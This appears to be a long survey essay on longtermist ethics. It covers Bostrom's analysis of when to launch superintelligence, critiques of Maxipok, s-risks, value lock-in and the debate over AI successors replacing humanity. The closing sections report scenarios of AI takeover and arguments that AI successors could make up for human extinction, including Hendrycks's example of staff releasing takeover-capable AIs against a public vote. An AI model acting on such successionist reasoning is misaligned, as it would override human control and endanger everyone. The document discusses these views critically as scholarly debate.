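Jones finds that the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Longer life loses its value more slowly than consumption does, because people who have enough possessions still want to stay alive. Bostrom's high limits come mostly from the prospect of longer life. Someone who expected AI to bring growth but no cure for ageing would have much less reason to accept those limits.

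### Who benefits and who decides

People differ widely around the average of 40 years. In the first timing model, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left would do best if the launch came in about four months. Someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait nearly 13 years.

Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. He argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarians do, moves the best launch date earlier. The date would move later if nobody gained much from living past about 70, but he thinks people hold that view mainly because old age today brings illness and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

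All these models also assume that everyone shares in the benefits. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years and the limit on risk would still be about 77%, but the other nine-tenths would take that risk without any benefit.

One LessWrong commenter made a related objection based on a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people killed. The first model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die. The commenter argued that few would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises,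 not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same.

That reply leaves open who should decide. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a mathematical statistician who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step. Answering a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. This defends the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Even a surgeon who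 was sure that an operation would add years to a patient's life would need the patient's consent, and here one company or government could be deciding for eight billion people.

### The wish that humanity continue

Most people alive today care about more than their own wellbeing. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He suspects that a defender of the paper would have to call such people confused about what they really want, and he rejects that as paternalism.

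Bostrom discusses concern for other people only when those people are already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it. A commenter on LessWrong argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom's method would count no loss in that case.

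Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said they belonged in the separate analysis he had set aside. He also argued that governments act more as if they served current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but many views lie between those two, and even a modest concern for the future, which doesn't require believing in 10⁵⁸ future lives, changes the answer. Following another commenter's suggestion, suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

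A rule that counts only people alive at the time could also lead to repeated delays, because each generation could find that waiting suits its members. When the chosen date arrived, new people would be alive with their own reasons to wait. Bostrom mentions this as one way a pause might become permanent. Under the same rule, an earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on any good enough chance of long life, and we might not be here if they had.

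### Whether readers will take it as advice

Häggström fears that policymakers and AI executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing ahead. He thinks the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by saying they merely follow from the chosen perspective. A LessWrong commenter predicted that people would quote the surgery analogy and leave out the assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible, and said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his overall position. He thinks its implications are worth knowing because it may be part of a more complicated ethical view.

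The paper says its analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. But the sentence in its conclusion that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" doesn't mention that this holds only if future generations don't count. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract, which contains the analogy and the slogan about harbours but not the disclaimer about policy. The abstract does mention the "person-affecting stance", but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss how much it excludes.

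### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In the models discussed so far, reducing risk takes time, and people alive today die during the delay. When reducing risk takes only money, counting just present people can justify a great deal of spending. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even by the standard cost-benefit rules they already use. They add that democratic governments couldn't base policy on astronomical value, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from voters.

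American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they decide whether a regulation, such as a road-safety rule, is worth its cost. The United States has about 340 million people. Cutting the chance that they all die in a catastrophe this decade by one in a thousand would save 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. A cut of one in a million would still be worth $3.4 billion.

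The answer then depends on how much such a cut would cost, which nobody knows well. If we apply them to dangers within our own lifetimes, Tarsney's two guesses about what $1 million could buy give very different costs. If it buys a cut of 1 in 10 billion, the more hopeful guess, saving one of the eight billion people alive today would cost about $1.25 million, which easily passes the usual test. A government that counted only Americans would pay about $29 million per life, which fails the test. If it buys a cut of only 1 in 50 trillion, the cautious guess, the cost would be about $6 billion per life, which could be justified only by counting future generations.

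### Where future people change the decision

The cheapest protections can be justified without appealing to astronomical value. Disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and tests of dangerous AI systems can all save enough lives among people alive today to justify their cost, if they reduce risk as cheaply as their supporters hope. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, a pause of months or a few years just before launching superintelligence is also in the interest of people alive today.

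The value of a shelter meant to preserve humanity depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose it could keep 10,000 people alive through a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. Counting only the occupants, it would save 100 lives in expectation and be worth about $1 billion. If their descendants count too, and the shelter would prevent extinction and allow 10¹⁶ future lives, it would be worth building at almost any price.

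The benefits to people alive today are usually not enough to justify delaying superintelligence for decades to cut the risk from a few percent to nearly zero, unless medicine conquers ageing by other means. Counting the astronomical number of people who might live later could justify the delay. People might also support it because they want humanity to continue, or because they think nobody may impose such a risk without consent, but then they have to defend those reasons rather than rely on the number of lives saved.

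Someone who counts only people alive today could agree with Ord that AI is the greatest danger and still disagree about how long to wait before launching it. A 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone would mean 800 million expected deaths, more than from any other risk on his list. But in Bostrom's simplest timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, a 1 in 10 risk is low enough to justify launching immediately.

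## Philosophical arguments about better and worse futures after survival

Most of the calculations so far concern whether people survive and for how long, not what they do with the time. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive may matter about as much as surviving. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in the series, think that a civilisation could avoid every catastrophe and still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

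### Survival multiplied by value

The example in the series' opening essay multiplied an 80% chance of survival by a tenth of the best feasible value to get 0.08, and removing all risk of catastrophe raised this to 0.10. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect:

0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10

So making surviving futures 25% better would be worth as much as eliminating all risk of extinction or AI takeover. The table compares the maximum possible gain from each kind of work. The first three rows use Forethought's figures, and the last assumes that survivors can expect to do nearly as well as possible.

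| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from making surviving futures the best feasible | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

The comparison therefore depends on the second column, which nobody can measure. In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that surviving futures would have less than 1% of their possible value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that new arguments moved him close to 10%, and that further analysis lowered his estimate to between 5% and 10%. An estimate that can change tenfold in response to philosophical arguments is a weak basis for a ratio of 36, though even a value of 50% would leave the two kinds of work far closer than Maxipok suggests.

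MacAskill adds an argument from the economist Philip Trammell. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly coordinated or badly led. If someone saves it at the last moment, it is likely to do worse afterwards than a world that never needed saving. Preventing extinction is therefore worth less than the average value of surviving futures would suggest.

### Why the best futures may be hard to reach

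In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure how good one future is relative to another. A future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if a coin flip between the best future and painless extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain. They conclude that most futures are less than half as valuable as the best one, including many that we would find wonderful. They concede that this isn't intuitive, and they don't say that anyone should take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

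Part of their case comes from history. For thousands of years most people lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims didn't think these were wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year. An environmentalist, a socialist and an opponent of abortion would each name a different catastrophe in the present world. They can't all be right, but any of them could have found a flaw that the others barely notice.

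Common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind too. Its hundred billion people might treat digital minds as property. They might fill their world with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if friendship and knowledge matter in themselves. If only bliss matters, a world of scholars and artists could be nearly as great a waste. And if more happy lives are always better, staying in one solar system would forgo almost all the value the future could have.

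Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply. Suppose a future scores between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, and its value is the product of those scores. A future with perfect scores on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.1, though its average score is 0.82. If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives has a value of about 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

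The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about space and population, in which case good scores would tend to occur together. Another problem, raised in the critical post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that no factor can fall below zero. The model therefore cannot represent a future that is worse than nothing, such as one that spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse replied that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant.

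He also warned that a future of "near zero" value need not be bleak. It could have a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible future and still be far better than anything people have known, with real joy and freedom.

### Whether anyone can improve the odds

MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the future after survival as the strongest objection to his view, and this is why he claims only that such work is "in the same ballpark" as work on survival. We know some ways to reduce the risk from a pandemic, but it is much less clear how to make a civilisation 2.5 percentage points closer to an ideal that nobody can describe. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that the case depends on finding convincing actions, and presents its own list only as potential actions.

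Some efforts to improve the future could backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with help from superintelligence. MacAskill's answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. Such a society could work out for itself what future to pursue.

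A reader in the discussion thread compared society to a ship and asked why anyone should steer for a tiny island that the crew will probably miss, when they could improve the ship and look for better waters. Viatopia is close to that advice, but the reader would settle for a very good future that was easy to reach and hard to lose. Someone who accepted the gambles in *No Easy Eutopia* might give up that security for a modest chance of something far better.

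### Dichotomy and the world government

If survivors could end up anywhere between worthless and ideal, Maxipok is unsafe as a general rule. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, makes this argument in detail. MacAskill and Guive Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. Compared with doing nothing, where these are *P*₀ and *K*₀, the action gains:

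(*P* − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P* × (*K* − *K*₀)

The left-hand part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part is the gain from improving futures in which humanity survives. Maxipok is a good guide only if the right-hand part is always small.

According to Dichotomy, nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nothing we do can move the future outside those two clusters. If this were true, we could help only by shifting probability from the low cluster to the high one, as Maxipok tells us to do.

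Their main example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would cut that to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1, then:

- Without it: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
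- With it: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction but loses 0.05 by making the future worse. Under Maxipok, it should still do this, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The example depends on the danger passing. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries and only a world government could stop them, the chance of surviving without it would be 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%, and the world government would be slightly better. Someone applying this argument to a real proposal would need to estimate how long the danger will last as well as how much freedom is worth.

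### Whether survivors would converge on good values

One defence of Dichotomy comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while others escape. Likewise, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%.

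They reply by imagining an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might learn what is good and not care. If he feared that moral arguments would change his mind, he could make sure he never heard them.

A more hopeful argument is that people may spend a larger share of their wealth on moral aims as they get richer. People soon have enough for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. Suppose a person would spend the first billion dollars on personal comforts and everything beyond that on moral aims. With a trillion dollars, 99.9% would go to those aims. Future people might be that rich, so most of the world's resources could go to moral aims even if people's moral motives are weak.

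Forethought thinks this argument has some force but sees little evidence for it so far. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Some selfish desires can also never be fully satisfied, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own more galaxies than a rival. And people who do spend everything on their ideals could have the wrong ones, and might, for example, build endless temples to a god who doesn't exist.

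Superintelligent advisers might correct some such mistakes, since many moral disputes rest on factual errors that they could clear up. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, one commenter argued that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than specifically to help chickens or cows, should come to agree as they pool their evidence.

But that works only for people who have this open-ended wish and who agree about what counts as evidence. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may strike most people as alien and unappealing. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same answer. Even two committed hedonists would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is best, and on what kind of mind produces it most efficiently.

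Trade could make up for some of this disagreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion reachable galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This gives some reason to expect more than 1% of the possible value, but not to expect the sharp split between success and failure that Dichotomy requires. Trade would help much less if two groups both wanted every galaxy for different purposes.

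### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy might also hold if the value of good futures soon reaches a ceiling. Suppose we add up all wellbeing and then apply a curve that flattens as it approaches 1. If common-sense utopia already scores 0.96, making it a billion times larger could add at most 0.04. Nearly every civilisation that avoided disaster would then score close to the maximum.

Many people's intuitions fit this view. Few would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. A ceiling on value is also one way to avoid fanaticism.

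However, the ceiling on value has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations don't fall far short of it, and high enough that the future can still be much better than the present.

It also matters what the ceiling applies to. If it limits the value of the whole universe, including any distant alien civilisations, humanity can probably add only a tiny amount to a very large total. A short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so in practice twice as much flourishing would still be about twice as good. The best thing to do today could also depend on how happy long-dead aliens were. Limiting the value of humanity's own contribution instead avoids both results, but Forethought objects that this can rank one gamble above another that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

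### The best uses of resources

Someone who rejects both convergence and a ceiling can still defend Dichotomy by claiming that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". For a hedonist, this might be a computer that generates pleasure as efficiently as physics allows. If almost everything else that people are likely to make has less than a thousandth of its value, then a future either produces valorium or achieves close to nothing.

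This claim does not follow from the fact that almost all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. Almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car, but General Motors makes working cars because it is trying to. The value of the future depends on what people are likely to make, and they will presumably be trying to make something good.

Evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only logarithmically with the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure behaves similarly.

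MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience physically possible followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years implicitly denies that the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times better than the best moments of their life. But people may be unable to imagine an experience that good, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make humans as happy as a mind could be. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

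They think Dichotomy fails even if the claim about valorium is true, because different groups may divide the universe among themselves. If people who want valorium control 30% of the galaxies, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value, and if they control 31%, it achieves about 31%. Small changes in ownership could then make large differences to the future's value without any existential catastrophe.

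A commenter on *Against Maxipok* drew the opposite conclusion. If space is divided among a vast number of groups, their successes and failures will average out, and most surviving futures will have about the same value, so all that matters is surviving until the division. This would be right if the average were fixed, but a rule that affects every group, such as a ban on owning digital minds, could change it.

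Other commenters defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. One suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could be locked in and would move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future with less than a tenth of its potential value, making them existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would find it far harder to agree on which values should last. These are good reasons to keep Maxipok in many practical cases, but they don't help in the world government case, where a supporter of Maxipok would have to notice the 5% loss and decide to break the rule.

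### Lock-in and the objection that effects fade

Maxipok could also be right if only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires, religions and constitutions eventually give way to others, so improving them may make no difference a million years from now.

This objection proves less than it seems to. If we can't influence what kind of civilisation exists in the far future, then all that matters is whether there is one. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AIs, so preventing a takeover would no longer be a priority for the sake of the long-run future.

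Preventing human extinction would be worth less if another civilisation replaced ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both chances as one half, our region would stay empty only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If the replacements were on average as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than if our region were certain to stay empty without us. These are guesses about unprecedented events, but anyone who gives them any weight can't treat extinction as the one event whose effects are certain to last.

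MacAskill's main reply is that the causes of change may be about to end. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it comes to rest in one slot. Rulers have never been able to choose exactly what the next generation would believe. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later regime might not need police if it could design citizens who never wanted to rebel. People might also edit their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party. And once engineers had invented everything worth inventing, no new technology would upset the order.

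*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, compares this change to the invention of writing. Writing preserved some of what people knew, but advanced AI could preserve entire minds, so a constitution enforced by AI could outlast a written one. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover.

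Critics doubt that any arrangement would be so stable. The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that values could stay fixed everywhere only if a single power took over. It calls this unlikely and argues that even such a power would meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* better, a post about MacAskill's essay, added that distant star systems couldn't stay in close enough contact to keep one culture. Identical AIs might not need contact, because each could check itself against a stored original. But they would still learn, and a commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that new evidence can gradually change what a mind's concepts mean, and so what its goals require.

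Lock-in could matter even if it lasted only a million years, which is several times longer than our species has existed. The harder problem is predicting whether its effects would be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that we can tell which of them would be good. For example, immortal rulers might entrench their prejudices or live long enough to learn from their mistakes. The argument for acting is much stronger when we can be fairly confident that the effect is bad, as with a cruel dictatorship, than when we are choosing between two decent constitutions.

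### S-risks and their causes

S-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, could arise in several ways:

- **Neglect.** People might create enormous numbers of digital minds to do useful work and ignore what those minds feel, much as factory farms ignore what animals feel.
- **Cruelty.** Forethought notes that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.
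- **Threats.** If one group cares deeply about animals, another could demand resources from it by threatening to torture animals, and might then carry out the threat.
- **The spread of nature.** Settlers might take wild animals to other planets without asking whether those animals' lives are worth living.

Forethought says little has been published about threats, partly because describing them could prompt people to make them. Threats may be hard to prevent even in a world where everyone can trade, because the institutions that let groups make binding promises could also let them make binding threats.

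Someone who weighs suffering heavily may rank these dangers above extinction, because a universe of tortured minds could be astronomically worse than an empty one. Suppose a future divides all its resources between producing happiness and producing equally intense suffering. If the two count equally, the future is bad overall only when more than half its resources go to suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much, that threshold falls to one-eleventh, and if it counts a million times as much, to about one part in a million.

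In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he notes that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce them. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt our present methods, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. MacAskill also admits that nobody yet knows how to make good futures better, so a similar doubt applies to the priority he favors.

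### When survival could be bad in expectation

S-risks become far more important if there is a limit to how good things can be but not to how bad they can be. MacAskill and Assadi find a limit on badness very implausible. They imagine an infernotopia in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times larger may not make it ten times better.

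Suppose, then, that common-sense utopia in one star system is close to the ceiling, and give it a value of 1. Suppose an infernotopia in one star system has a value of −1. With about 10²² star systems in reach, the worst future has a value of about −10²². If the chance of that future is *p*, and every other future is a utopia, the expected value of survival is roughly:

1 − *p* × 10²²

This is negative if *p* is greater than one in 10²². Nobody could honestly claim to be that sure the worst won't happen, so on this view humanity's survival is worse in expectation than extinction.

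Even if the view also limits badness, a relatively small amount of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose we apply separate limits to good and bad things and then add the results. If one star system of utopia takes us more than halfway to the upper limit, one star system of equally intense suffering takes us more than halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that flourished in every other system would then have less than half the best possible value. We could avoid this by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a future with a million galaxies of torture, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would become mostly great if someone added a single utopian star system.

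Forethought compares a safe plan with an ambitious one under three views. The safe plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table shows the plans' expected values, calculated from Forethought's illustrative numbers on the assumption that the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

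| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The scale sets the best future at 1 and extinction at 0 on every view. If we averaged the three rows, the last would determine the result, partly because of this scale. If we instead assume that suffering is equally bad on every view, the potential gains look largest on the view without limits, and the ambitious plan can score higher. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose the scale.

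MacAskill and Assadi don't endorse the conclusion that extinction would be better. They present it as a reason to doubt that a ceiling on value can support Maxipok. The conclusion also brings back fanaticism, since a chance of one in 10²² outweighs everything else. Anyone who adopted a ceiling to stop tiny probabilities of heaven from dominating their decisions has little reason to let tiny probabilities of hell do so.

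A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely because people who would rather die could end their lives. The commenter makes an exception for suffering created as a threat, but beings who can't end their lives are a larger exception. These include farmed animals and any digital minds whose owners don't give them that option.

Human extinction might not prevent future suffering. If another species or an alien civilisation would probably replace us, our region of space could still fill with suffering, and no humans would be there to oppose it. A person who fears that outcome might do more good by making future powers less cruel, which would also be far easier to justify to people alive today.

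### Which risks move up the ranking

If Maxipok is unsafe to rely on, three dangers that needn't kill anyone are comparable in importance to extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* would include them among "grand challenges", meaning events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

Concentration of power harms the people who live under it, and it also makes it less likely that anyone in power will pursue what is truly best. Suppose one person in a million would discover and pursue it. Among eight billion people, there would be about 8,000 such people, who could bargain for a share of the future. A ruling committee of 100 would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. MacAskill and Assadi therefore favour spreading control of advanced AI across several countries and companies.

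People could make a grave mistake by giving digital minds too few rights or too many. If owners can treat digital minds however they like, the largest population in history might have no protection. If digital minds get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote humans on everything, which would be a disaster if something about human values is worth keeping.

The division of space could settle who controls almost all the resources anyone will ever have. Letting the first arrivals keep what they claim would reward whoever was most willing to grab it, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Equal shares might give galaxies to people who would waste them or use them to cause harm. Waiting would lose very little, because so few galaxies move out of reach each year. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that treaties on space and digital rights should lapse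 unless governments renew them, which would limit the damage from a bad first attempt.

| If this is true | These risks move up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dichotomy holds | Extinction and AI takeover | Survivors' choices make little difference |
| Twice the resources, used well, are twice as good | Division of space, concentration of power | Nearly all resources lie beyond the Solar System |
| A small utopia is nearly as good as possible, and its good can outweigh some bad | Extinction, then concentration of power | A small share of resources is enough, but a single ruler could refuse even that |
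| Suffering counts separately or without limit | Treatment of digital minds, threats, cruel rulers | Even a little suffering on a cosmic scale can outweigh a utopia |
| Most effects fade | Extinction of all civilisation | Only the presence or absence of a civilisation lasts |

AI stays near the top in most of these rows, but the feared outcome differs between them. Much of the case for prioritizing AI concerns systems that disobey their makers. An obedient superintelligence could be just as dangerous if it served a dictator or enforced a bad constitution forever, so solving the technical problem of control could leave much of the risk or even increase it.

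A policy that reduces one of these dangers can also increase the other. Suppose a single international AI project would cut the risk of takeover from Ord's 10% to 5% but would also concentrate power. If takeover counts as a total loss, the project would raise the expected value of the future only if the concentration of power made surviving futures less than about 5.3% worse.

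## The dispute over whether AI successors would make up for human extinction

Counting an AI takeover as a total loss assumes that the AIs' own lives would be worth nothing. If AIs can be happy, a takeover that killed every human might still leave behind a civilisation of astronomical value. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that we should welcome successors like these, a view known as successionism. Others think this is one of the most dangerous ideas in the AI industry.

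### Extinction without existential catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any intelligent life from Earth, so human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe if flourishing AIs replaced us.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks discusses this distinction in his AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He writes that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for a threat to intelligent life of any kind from Earth and "hx-risk" for a threat to humans in particular. Hendrycks thinks hx-risk deserves far more weight than utilitarians give it.

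| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone, and no other civilisation follows | Yes | Yes |
| AIs that feel nothing replace us | Yes, if value requires experience | Yes |
| Flourishing, conscious AIs replace us | Perhaps not | Yes |
| AIs rule a nearly worthless future but keep some humans alive | Yes | No |
| Everyone moves into a computer | Perhaps not | Disputed |

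The last row comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which asks whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations, or computer copies of human minds, were still running. ARCHES leaves the question open but suggests that people might still agree more easily on which events count as human extinction than on what would benefit humanity. That is a practical reason to make human survival the goal, though people would no longer agree if some used "humanity" to mean our species and others used it to mean anything descended from our species.

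### How the total view could accept the exchange

*Eigenism* (2026), a paper that proposes an alternative to utilitarianism, describes a "temptation of replacement". Human lives are fragile and take a lot of resources to sustain, and the same resources might support many more contented digital minds. In a hypothetical case, the choice is between ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 10 and a trillion digital minds at a level of 2.

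- Humans: 10 billion × 10 = 100 billion units
- Digital minds: 1 trillion × 2 = 2 trillion units

On the total view, the digital population is 20 times better than the human one, even though each digital mind is only a fifth as well off as a human. If AIs could be happier than humans, the gap would be wider.

The total view counts the deaths of people alive today, but they matter very little compared with the whole future. Suppose 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake and killing everyone counts as losing another eight billion. Those deaths add less than a millionth to the total, so an AI civilisation that was better than ours by one part in a million would outweigh them. The large numbers that make extinction look astronomically bad can also make it look like a small loss if AI successors replace us.

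Häggström discusses an extreme case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). If pleasure is all that matters, a superintelligence that acted morally would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so it would kill us and use the material. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested setting aside a small preserve for humans, such as the Milky Way, and devoting the other galaxies to pleasure.

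A later paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman describes a similar split, with 99.99% of resources for AIs that are very efficient at being happy and 0.01% for humans. The human share would be two million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, so Hendrycks understates it when he compares it to a terrarium. But he is right that the split shows what a strict utilitarian would choose if both groups couldn't be satisfied. If humans add only a ten-thousandth of the total value, a strict utilitarian would give up their survival to make the happy AI cosmos a hundredth of a percentage point more likely.

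### Hendrycks's charge against people at AI companies

Hendrycks claims that a large fraction of people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean utilitarian. He thinks they could be dangerous without wanting human extinction. In his main example, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Some employees believe that AIs would make better decisions and that the vote would lock in a much worse future, so they release AIs capable of taking over. They accept some risk of extinction for a larger good.

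He offers three kinds of evidence:

- **Estimates.** Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, puts the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior at about 10%. He thinks another 5% or so accept it because AI will be fitter to survive.
- **Personal and professional ties.** Several influential people at Anthropic have worked with, lived with or married founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists hold leading alignment jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind.
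- **Published arguments.** Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

This evidence shows that the view has some influential sympathisers, but not how many people at AI companies would act on it. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and someone who expects AIs to be morally superior needn't be a utilitarian. Friendships and marriages are weak evidence of what anyone would do in a crisis. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. Hendrycks also allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

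Some people in the AI industry may accept the end of human control without wanting it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but thought it much better than everyone dying. He had given up on the alternatives. That is a different problem from preferring AIs to people, and arguments against utilitarianism wouldn't solve it.

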